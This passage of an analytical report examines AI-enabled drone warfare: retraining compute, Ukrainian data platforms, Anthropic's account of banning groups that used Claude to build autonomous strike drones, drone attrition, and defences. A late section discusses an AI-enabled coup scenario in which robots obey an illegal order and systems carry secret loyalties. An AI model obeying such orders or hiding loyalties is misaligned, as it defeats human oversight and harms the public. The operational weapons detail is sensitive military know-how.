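The force might also be slow to realise that a model was failing. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* discusses monitoring a model after deployment to catch distribution shift as it appears. Such monitoring is much less useful if the drone cannot report the results.

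Labelling means drawing a box around each object in a picture and naming it. Ukraine's defence ministry didn't have enough staff for this, so volunteers and companies helped, following common rules. If one picture takes 30 seconds, 50,000 pictures take about 417 hours, or a little over five days for ten people working eight hours a day. An existing model can draw most of the boxes first, and people can then correct them. An update may need only a few thousand new pictures, added to the old ones.

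Testing requires pictures that the developers kept out of the training data. The ministry's test pictures of a particular Russian tank show it in different colours, under camouflage, in bushes and beneath an anti-drone net. A developer in a hurry could skip testing, but might then send out a model that recognises tanks under nets but also mistakes tractors for tanks.

Distributing the updated model is the easiest step. A small image model takes up about 10 MB, so a crew can copy it from a memory card before launch. Even a slow link of 100 kilobits a second could send it in about 13 minutes.

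### Who holds the pictures

The images stored in a data center may matter more than its processors. Ukraine's main collection belongs to Avengers Labs, a defence ministry platform where approved companies train models. It holds 5 million labelled frames, most of them from the Delta system, and the ministry keeps adding more, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*. Models trained on these frames support terminal guidance and drones that search an assigned area for targets on their own. The ministry says private companies would find it virtually impossible to build a comparable collection. It has an interest in promoting its platform, but few companies have access to that much combat footage.

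More than 100 Ukrainian companies were using a second platform, Brave1 Dataroom, by June 2026, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*. Its pictures of flying targets cover different weather, times of day and sensors. Training on this kind of variation makes a detector less likely to fail when conditions change.

Foreign companies now depend on the collection too. Ukraine agreed in August 2026 to give Britain access to Avengers Labs, after announcing a similar partnership with Germany in April (Antoniuk, 2026, *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI*). British companies have to work inside a secure perimeter and can't download the underlying data (Livingstone, 2026, *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*). Ukraine also delays releasing the data to protect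 soldiers who are still fighting.

If the platform failed, companies would keep any finished models they had taken away, but they couldn't train on the collection again. Security rules, not file sizes, create this dependence. At 0.2–1 MB per compressed picture, 5 million pictures take up 1–5 TB, which fits on one or two ordinary disks. A ministry that expected to lose its main site could store copies elsewhere, but the enemy would then have more places to steal them from. The copies would still go out of date unless crews kept bringing in new footage.

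Synthetic images can partly replace new footage. Stein and colleagues used two open-weight image-editing models to add camouflage to existing photographs of vehicles. After retraining on images from the better model, the detector scored 69.9 on real camouflaged vehicles, up from 56.8, which recovered about 44% of the loss. The image editing ran on a single graphics processor. The method worked well for leaves and nets, which are common in ordinary photographs, but didn't help with a specialised military camouflage that was probably rare in the editing models' training data. A force could therefore prepare for some changes in camouflage without new footage, but only if it knew roughly what the new camouflage looked like.

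### What one computer can train

Training a small image model takes little computing. A generic one needs perhaps 90 billion operations each time it processes a picture. Training on 50,000 pictures, 100 times each, would take 90 billion × 50,000 × 100, or 4.5 × 10¹⁷ operations. A computer with one good graphics processor might perform 5 × 10¹³ operations a second, so it would finish in 9,000 seconds, or 2.5 hours.

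Developers of frontier models rarely publish how much computing they used for training. The research group Epoch AI estimated that Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. That is about a billion times as much as the small image model took. The largest training runs since then have probably used more.

For language models, training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token of text, which gives the two middle figures in this table.

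| Job | Operations | Time on one computer at 5 × 10¹³ operations a second |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain a small image model on 50,000 pictures | 4.5 × 10¹⁷ | 2.5 hours |
| Adapt an 8-billion-parameter language model with 100 million tokens | 4.8 × 10¹⁸ | 27 hours |
| Train the same language model from scratch on 15 trillion tokens | 7.2 × 10²³ | about 460 years |
| Train a frontier model | 5 × 10²⁶ | about 320,000 years |

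A data center with 100,000 processors, each ten times as fast as the one in the table, could complete the frontier run in about four months. Training the 8-billion-parameter model from scratch would take a thousand such processors about 17 days, so it also needs a data center, but a much smaller one.

These estimates are rough, but the conclusion would hold even if they were far off. If the image model needed ten times as much computing, one machine would still finish training it in about a day. Lenhard and colleagues trained larger detectors on almost 190,000 pictures, using four data-center processors. A similar run might take a few days on the single computer in the table.

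Developers can also adapt a large model on one machine by leaving its original parameters fixed and training a much smaller set of added ones. Stein and colleagues adapted their image-editing model this way on a single processor with 45 GB of memory.

A force could retrain its recognition models and adapt existing language models in a workshop with a generator. It would need a large data center only to create new general-purpose models. For image models, collecting and labeling the pictures would take longer than training the model on them.

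### The drone developers who lost access to Claude

*Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published by the American company Anthropic in September 2026, describes a small team in Russia, probably freelancers, who depended on remote computing to develop their drones but not to fly them. In mid-May, they began work on a swarm of one-way FPV drones, which they designed to select targets, including people, and attack with no human in the loop.

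The group used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to write and test software, and rented a server with graphics processors to train its own models. The finished drones were meant to rely on onboard models, including a small language model that would decide whether a drone should attack, observe or go home. The group tested its software in simulation and loaded code onto real circuit boards. Anthropic does not report any flight by the swarm.

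Anthropic then banned the accounts, which ended the group's access to Claude through them. The ban couldn't delete the code Claude had already written, because Claude had been saving it directly into the group's own project files. Anthropic mentions no action against the rented server. The group therefore lost a fast way to write new software and repair faults, but kept whatever already worked. It could have continued by hand or with another company's model.

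Anthropic is the only source for this case. The Insider's *Anthropic says it disrupted a Russia-based operation* (2026) retells its account without adding independent evidence. Anthropic could see what the group asked Claude to do, so it was well placed to describe that part of the work. It knew much less about what the group did elsewhere and couldn't verify the group's claim to have received money from Russia's defence ministry.

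The same report describes a weapons team in northern Yemen that depended on Claude in a similar way. The team test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours was asking Claude what had gone wrong. After the ban it could no longer do that, but it had already built simulation tools that worked offline, without Claude.

A ban is also easier to get around than the destruction of a data center. Anthropic describes an unrelated case, involving virus research, in which a banned reseller regained access within days. Claude was still running, so the reseller only needed new accounts, which would have been useless if the data centers had stopped.

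### What a stronger model adds

On 10 September 2026 Anthropic also published *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models*, whose tests give some idea of what such developers lose when they lose access to a frontier model. In the tests, AI models wrote flight software for a simulated small drone, saw the results of trial flights and revised their work. The table compares Claude Opus 5, the strongest closed model in most of the flight tests, with Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model.

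| Simulated task | Claude Opus 5 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching a parked, brightly coloured vehicle | 80% | 15% |
| Reaching a vehicle, average of nine levels of difficulty | 20% | 1.6% |
| Dropping a load within 5 m of a fixed target | nearly 100% | 83% |
| Dropping a load within 5 m of a slowly moving target | 76% | 53% |

None of the models' software could consistently reach vehicles that were camouflaged, dodging or surrounded by decoys. When the simulation jammed or spoofed the satellite signal, Kimi K3's software left the drone more than 100 m from its destination. Opus 5's software typically got within 15–20 m when the signal dropped out, but did poorly against a subtle false signal.

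The simulations are weak evidence about real weapons, since the images were simpler than a real camera's and nobody built anything. The tests may also understate what developers could achieve, because the models had no internet access and no engineer to help them, so Anthropic calls the results a floor. Both companies have released newer models since.

The tests measured how well a model writes software before a flight, not how well it flies a drone. The finished program runs without Claude or Kimi, so losing the better model would slow development of the next version but wouldn't affect the current one.

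### Could downloaded models take over?

A force that expected to lose access to Claude or ChatGPT could download an open-weight model and run it on its own server. No company could then withdraw the model or see how the force used it. The best open-weight models are not far behind closed ones. In December 2026 the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. In October, Epoch AI estimated the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

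A lag of a few months would hardly matter for routine work such as fixing ordinary software or checking labels. It could matter much more for difficult specialised tasks, where one generation of models may mostly fail and the next mostly succeed. The gap also varies by task. In Anthropic's test of locating photographs, Kimi K3's median error was 385 km, compared with 37 km for the best Claude model. In a similar test with people's social media posts, the errors were 26 and 20 km.

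The lag would also grow if the force stopped receiving new models. A force that started three months behind would be nine months behind after half a year if everyone else kept improving at the same rate. But a new open-weight model fits on a single disk, so the force could still receive one without a working network. New models would stop arriving only if the companies that train them stopped releasing them or lost their own data centers.

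The capacity of local servers may be a bigger problem than the quality of the models they run. A single server could help a small team of engineers. The Yemeni team, for instance, ran several copies of Claude at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code. The same server couldn't handle requests from thousands of staff officers.

Anthropic found that a China-based developer of software for attacking air defences ran a local model on an internal network and connected it to that software. The developer also used Claude, which suggests that the local model wasn't a complete replacement, although convenience could also explain why the developer used both. The evidence for open-weight models is better in narrower jobs, such as generating the artificial camouflage pictures that improved a real detector.

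Downloaded models could take over much of the everyday engineering, but they would work less well for the hardest design work and for services that need a lot of computing at once.

### Losing improvement and losing function

Ukraine's Avengers system analyses more than 100,000 drone video streams a month and detects 70% of enemy targets in real time, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, which gives no false-alarm rate. If the system's central computers failed, this analysis would stop at once, and people would have to watch about 3,300 streams a day. The loss would affect the army within minutes.

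Training would stop too, so the models would no longer improve. This would affect the army only when conditions changed, perhaps after a few weeks if the enemy adopted a new kind of netting, or not for years if the targets were buildings. By then, the army might have set up a local workshop to retrain its models.

A force with an outdated model also needs more drones. Suppose a drone recognises its target 80% of the time, and new camouflage lowers this to 50%. The force then needs 60% more drones for the same number of hits. If local retraining raises the rate to 65%, it needs 23% more than it did before the camouflage appeared. A force with a large stockpile could sustain the extra use for months, but one already short of drones would soon have to choose which targets to give up.

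## Replacing losses, supplies and human crews

A force uses up its machines even if all their onboard models work. Enemies shoot some down, others crash, and a one-way drone destroys itself even when it succeeds. After losing its data centers, the force could keep attacking only while it had machines left and people to launch them. It might therefore run out of stocks, working factories or crews long before its software failed.

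### How quickly the machines run out

A force with 10,000 one-way drones that uses 500 a day runs out after 20 days. If factories deliver p new drones a day, the stock shrinks by 500 − p a day and lasts 10,000/(500 − p) days. Building 100 a day adds five days. Raising production from 300 to 400 a day adds 50 days, and at 500 a day the stock never runs out.

Russia was trying to build 11,000 strike drones in August 2026, or about 355 a day, according to TechRadar's *Russia is racing to build eleven thousand strike drones this month*. With that output, the same stock would last 69 days.

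A fleet of reusable machines loses fewer each day as it shrinks, because fewer are left to fly. If 2% fail to return from each sortie (one trip out and back), the share left after n sorties is 0.98ⁿ. About half are left after 34 sorties, or 17 days at two sorties a day.

| Force | Replacement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 one-way drones, 500 used a day | none | gone after 20 days |
| the same | 250 new drones a day | gone after 40 days |
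| the same | 400 new drones a day | gone after 100 days |
| 1,000 reusable machines, 2% lost per sortie, two sorties a day | none | 500 left after 17 days, 100 after 57 |
| the same | crews recover and repair half of the losses | 500 left after about 34 days |
| the same | 20 new machines a day | falls towards about 500 and stays there |

The last row levels off because a fleet of 1,000 loses about 40 machines a day, but a fleet of 500 loses only about 20, which the workshop can replace.

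At a loss rate of 2% per sortie, a reusable drone flies 50 sorties on average before it is lost, so 200 of them could drop as many loads as 10,000 one-way drones. At 5%, the average falls to 20 sorties and half the fleet is lost within a week.

Better guidance also makes a stock of drones last longer. CSIS reports that AI guidance can cut the number of drones needed per target from eight or nine to one or two. A force attacking 60 targets a day would then need about 90 drones a day instead of 510, and its stock of 10,000 would last 111 days. This is probably a best case, because the drones-per-target figure comes from the same interviews as the doubtful 70–80% success rate.

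Five hundred drones a day is modest for this war. Ukraine neutralised more than 43,000 small front-line drones in October 2026, or almost 1,400 a day, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine (*Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October*, 2026). Those losses alone would use up 10,000 drones in about a week.

A group controlling a city that has no air defences could make its drones last much longer. If it carried out 20 attacks a day and used one drone in each, 10,000 drones would last 500 days. Drones that old might be nearly useless against an army, since battlefield technology changes every few months, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Drone War Is Changing Every Few Months*.

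### Stopping drones that jamming can't stop

If a drone navigates and picks its target with its own camera, the defender has to damage or block the drone itself. A spokesman for The Fourth Law, which sells the TFL-1 guidance module, explained to LB.ua in October 2026 why jamming may be losing its effect. The company has a commercial interest in that claim, but the principle is sound.

The defender first has to find the drone. Radio detectors miss drones that send no signals, but Ukraine also uses ground and airborne radars, other sensors, and software, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia Sends Hundreds of Drones and Missiles at Ukraine a Day*.

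Guns are the oldest defence against drones. Ukraine's mobile fire groups are small teams with machine guns or light cannon, usually on pickup trucks. According to *Ukraine's sky has two kinds of threats now* (Zoria, 2026), these teams and interceptor drones catch most slow drones. The ammunition is cheap, but the teams have to be near the drone's path. A gun with a range of 1.5 km can cover at most 3 km of that path. A drone flying at 180 km/h crosses that distance in a minute, and a jet-powered one at 500 km/h crosses it in about 22 seconds.

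In 2026 Ukraine began using interceptor drones, which can chase their targets, on a large scale. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) reports that the interceptors flew nearly 55% more combat sorties in March than in February and had destroyed more than 3,500 drones by May. Russia then turned to jet-powered drones, launching about 350 in June and 1,500 in July, and the share that Ukraine stopped began to fall.

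By late November, Ukraine was shooting down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week and neutralising 91% of other drones (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*). It failed to stop 255 jets and roughly 70 others. The percentages imply that Russia launched about 1,100 jets and 780 other drones that week, so it had shifted most of its effort to jets, which were harder to stop.

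The share of drones that defenders stop greatly affects how long an attacker's stock lasts. To get 45 drones through each day, the attacker would have to launch 500 if defenders stopped 91%, but only about 196 if they stopped 77%. A stock of 10,000 drones would last 20 days in the first case and 51 days in the second.

These rates may be too high for fully autonomous drones, because "neutralised" can include drones that electronic warfare sent off course, and the ministry lists electronic warfare among its defences. Official counts also vary with what they include. The ministry's October total comes to 7,143 Shahed-type drones, jets and decoys, while the Armed Forces of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defence neutralised over 4,800 russian Shahed drones in October* gives a much lower number for the same month, perhaps because it leaves out some of these types.

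When attacks come every night, the cost of air defence matters as much as its accuracy. *Ukraine's top war charity names only way to save* (Mukhina, 2026) puts the cost of shooting down one jet drone at between $2,000 and $4 million, depending on the weapon. The higher figure is roughly the price of a Patriot missile. Stopping 1,000 jet drones a week would therefore cost between $2 million and $4 billion, even if every shot hit. The charity behind the estimate, which raises money for drones, argues that only cheap interceptors keep air defence affordable. The figures support that argument, provided that cheap interceptors can catch the jet drones.

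Nets work against drones regardless of the software they carry. Both armies hang them over roads and around positions near the front, where they catch small drones or make them explode at a distance. They are cheap and need no power or operator. But an explosion can tear a hole that someone has to mend, wind and snow can bring nets down, and a large long-range drone can break through.

A laser heats one spot on a drone until something fails. Britain's defence ministry said in 2025 that its DragonFire laser had shot down fast drones in trials at about £10 a shot. That price excludes the laser and its crew. Fog, rain and cloud weaken the beam, and the laser can hit only one drone at a time. If each took five seconds, it could stop at most 12 a minute.

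High-power microwave weapons can stop several drones at once because their wide beam disrupts any electronics inside it. In August 2025 the American company Epirus reported disabling 49 drones with a single pulse at a demonstration in Indiana. The main limit is range. A British weapon that the defence ministry tested in 2025 against more than 100 drones in total reached about 1 km. At that range, one weapon covers about 3 km², so a city of 300 km² would need almost a hundred.

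A demonstration arranged by the developer is weaker evidence than results in combat, and the ministry mentioned neither lasers nor microwaves in its account of October's interceptions. For now, guns, missiles, aircraft and interceptor drones make most of the physical interceptions. A town without any of them could do little against a drone that jamming doesn't affect, except hang nets and keep people under cover.

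### Parts that a force could store

The part that runs out first limits how many drones a force can build. A quadcopter needs four motors, so a force with 10,000 computers and 20,000 motors can build 5,000 drones. Most of the parts would last for years in storage.

| Supply | How well it keeps | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Batteries | A few years, with some loss of capacity | Fire risk, and they need power for charging |
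| Motors | Many years | The magnets come mostly from China |
| Cameras | Many years | Newer drones may need better ones |
| Explosives | Years, in good conditions | One hit can destroy a whole depot |
| Small computers | Many years | Their models and maps go out of date |

The computers would be the easiest to store. At 80 grams each, 10,000 boards weigh 800 kg and fit in a van. The same number of 600-gram batteries would weigh six tonnes. The force would also need a power supply to recharge them, although a generator would be enough for small drones. Charging 500 batteries of 100 watt-hours each takes about 50 kilowatt-hours, plus losses, which is about the capacity of a small electric car's battery.

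Factories are harder to replace than parts. Russia is adding assembly buildings at Alabuga, in Tatarstan, and early in 2026 a Chinese state-owned company supplied Russia with 46 tonnes of raw material for carbon fibre, according to Harasym and colleagues. China has banned the sale of key drone components to Ukraine, and CSIS lists the ban among the pressures that have shaped Ukrainian drone technology. A military that lost a supplier could still use the drones it had in storage, but its stock would run down because factories would no longer keep refilling it.

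### How Nvidia computers reach Russian drones

Nvidia doesn't sell its Jetson computers in Russia, but Russian buyers can get them through resale markets, as Ruberry notes. The Finnish broadcaster Yle examined customs records and found that Russian companies had bought more than €100 million worth of Nvidia products since the full-scale invasion began. More than 300 companies supplied them, from countries including China, Thailand, Serbia and the United Arab Emirates, and most made only one such sale, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Russia purchased more than €100 million worth of Nvidia chips*.

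One-off sellers make the trade hard to stop because a government can usually blacklist a company only after finding the sale. Nearly 80 of the sellers have appeared on American or European sanctions lists, according to TechSpot's *At least $108 million in Nvidia hardware has reached Russia*. Investigators nonetheless found a Jetson Orin from March 2025, three years after the invasion, in a Russian cruise missile. Nvidia told TechSpot in 2025 that it would cut off any Jetson distributor it found breaking US export controls.

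The €100 million includes many products besides drone computers, so it doesn't show how many drones Russia could equip. But 10,000 drone computers at $300 each would cost only $3 million, less than 3% of the total.

By 13 November 2026, Ukraine's public database of foreign parts in Russian weapons held 6,377 component records, nine of them for Nvidia products, according to *Nvidia AI Computers Keep Turning Up in Russian Drones and Missiles* (Jackson, 2026). The records don't show how many of each component Russia has used. Still, they suggest that an effective blockade would have to cover many manufacturers, and that Nvidia gets most of the attention because its computers run the AI.

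Supply routes can also fail suddenly. In November 2026 a route through China for Nvidia's much larger data-center processors broke down, and the Chinese intermediaries ran short, RBC-Ukraine reported, citing Gamers Nexus. A similar failure for drone computers would hurt a force that bought them each month, while a force with a vanload in stock could keep operating until some other supply ran out.

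### The people behind the machines

People still do most of the work on the ground. Nobody steered the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia while it was in flight, but operators still had to launch it toward the gas station, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*.

Each attack now takes far fewer people than it used to. Radio Svoboda reported in June 2026 that Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, a separate branch for drones, make up 2.5% of the country's military personnel but account for 35% of the targets hit. If the military has about 900,000 people, 2.5% is roughly 22,000. These percentages overstate what the drone forces achieve on their own, because they rely on infantry to hold the line and on other units for supplies and information.

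Many drone crews also serve outside that branch. Ukraine's Ground Forces have their own Drone Forces, which Ukrinform, the state news agency, described in October 2026 as a system built into the rest of the army. It said drones caused up to 80% of hits on enemy soldiers and provided 70% of reconnaissance. *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, 2026) reports that Mykhailo Fedorov, the former defence minister, put the drones' share of all battlefield strikes at 95%. The 80% and 95% figures measure different things, and Fedorov was arguing for an "Army of Robots", but by both measures drones now do most of the damage.

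Drones and robots haven't ended the need for recruits. In September, Ukraine was forming its second new drone brigade of the year and already recruiting for it (Stanovych, 2026, *Second drone brigade in two months*).

There is no public figure for the crew needed for 500 launches a day, but it can be roughly estimated. If a crew of four launches ten drones a day, 50 crews, or 200 people, could handle the launches. Doubling that to cover transport, repairs, charging and rest gives 400 people. The attack near Lyptsi used up to three people per machine, including planners, and at that ratio 500 launches would take up to 1,500 people. Both estimates are far smaller than an ordinary army, but they exclude factory workers.

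In some sectors of the Ukrainian front, no more than 12 fighters hold 5–10 km, alongside machines and what *'We don't have infantry'* (Livingstone, 2026) calls "skeleton crews". But the army still depends on people's willingness to serve. According to the same report, about 200,000 Ukrainian troops were absent without leave in January 2026, and many front-line units had only 50–60% of their intended strength. The absent soldiers had many reasons to leave, such as exhaustion, so their number is weak evidence of how many would refuse an illegal order.

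### Would machines remove the soldiers who refuse?

A leader who wants to seize power illegally normally needs the help of soldiers, who can refuse. In August 1991 officers of the Soviet Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. A leader who used drones with onboard models would depend less on soldiers' consent, because such drones attack whatever their software selects.

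Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in March 2026 that human soldiers can question or refuse unlawful commands, but that a very small group or one leader could in theory control 10 million autonomous drones, according to Business Today's *'Misused AI could let a single leader control a 10-million drone army'* (2026). The Decoder summarises his main worry about such weapons in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* as there being too few "fingers on the button".

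Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, develops the argument in more detail. Even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, who all hold some power. AI systems loyal to one person could replace them. In one scenario, an army under pressure from a rival rushes to buy robot soldiers. The developers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state but don't make clear which comes first. If the head of state orders something illegal, some of the robots will obey.

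In that scenario, the loyalty comes from a gap in the instructions that a later leader can exploit, so nobody has to plan a coup in advance. The report also considers secret loyalties, which someone could train into a system that appears to serve the whole institution.

The argument assumes AI far beyond what existed in 2025, and it concerns much more than drones. Its weakest point is that the machines described so far still need many people. If one worker could charge, arm and repair 100 drones, 10 million drones would need 100,000 workers. Building that many at Ukraine's 2024 rate of 2 million a year would take five years. The project would be hard to hide, and many of the people involved could refuse to cooperate, leak the plans or sabotage the machines.

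But a force large enough to frighten one capital might need only the 400 people in the earlier estimate. A leader could pick them for loyalty, which is impossible with a whole army. If 10% of them refused, the rest could still launch 450 drones a day instead of 500. Refusals would stop the attacks only if they came from most of the crews or from people with skills nobody else could supply.

Distance also weakens the check that comes from people's ability to refuse. A soldier facing a crowd can see whom he has been told to shoot, but someone charging batteries in a warehouse may believe the drones are for the border and learn the truth only from the news. A factory worker who then refuses to continue can't recall the drones already delivered. The crews and workers therefore give society some protection, but less than the same number of soldiers who had to pull the trigger themselves.

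The protection would be stronger if independent groups controlled different steps. For example, one group could keep the drones and another the explosives, with neither able to release its part alone. Armies have long used such rules for nuclear weapons. *AI-enabled coups* argues more generally that countermeasures could make the risk very low if work on them begins early.

### How far automation could replace the crews

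Some of the crews' work is already easy to automate. Commercial docking stations can launch, land and recharge small drones without anyone present. A US Army ground robot has carried and launched attack drones, and a Ukrainian one has driven itself almost 20 km along a prepared route. A force could combine these systems to keep reconnaissance drones flying over a town for days with very few people nearby.

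One-way attack drones need more handling, because each flight uses up a drone and its explosive. A crew could load a hundred into launch containers and leave them, roughly as Ukraine did with the drones hidden in trucks for Operation Spiderweb. Nobody would have to be there on the day of the attack, but people would still have to load the containers beforehand and refill them afterwards.

Repair is the hardest job to hand over to robots. Every damaged machine is different, and the mechanic has to find the fault, take the machine apart and improvise if a part is missing. Robots are still far from being able to do this. In the best published household test, Figure's robots completed 56% of their chores. A force could avoid most repairs by throwing damaged drones away, but it would use up its stock faster.

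Robots might eventually be cheap enough to do much of this work. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run, and that this could fall below $1 after mass production. The estimate doesn't show whether a robot can do the job, and robots also break down. If each needed one hour of human repair for every 100 hours of work, 1,000 robots working around the clock would keep ten mechanics busy at all times, and it is much easier to choose ten people for their loyalty than 400.

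Factories would probably keep human workers the longest. A drone depends on mines, magnet makers, battery plants and chip factories in several countries, and no small group could automate them all in secret. A leader who needed new drones would therefore still depend on those workers, but one who expected to win within three weeks could start with a stockpile of 10,000, use 500 a day and finish before a strike by factory workers had any effect.
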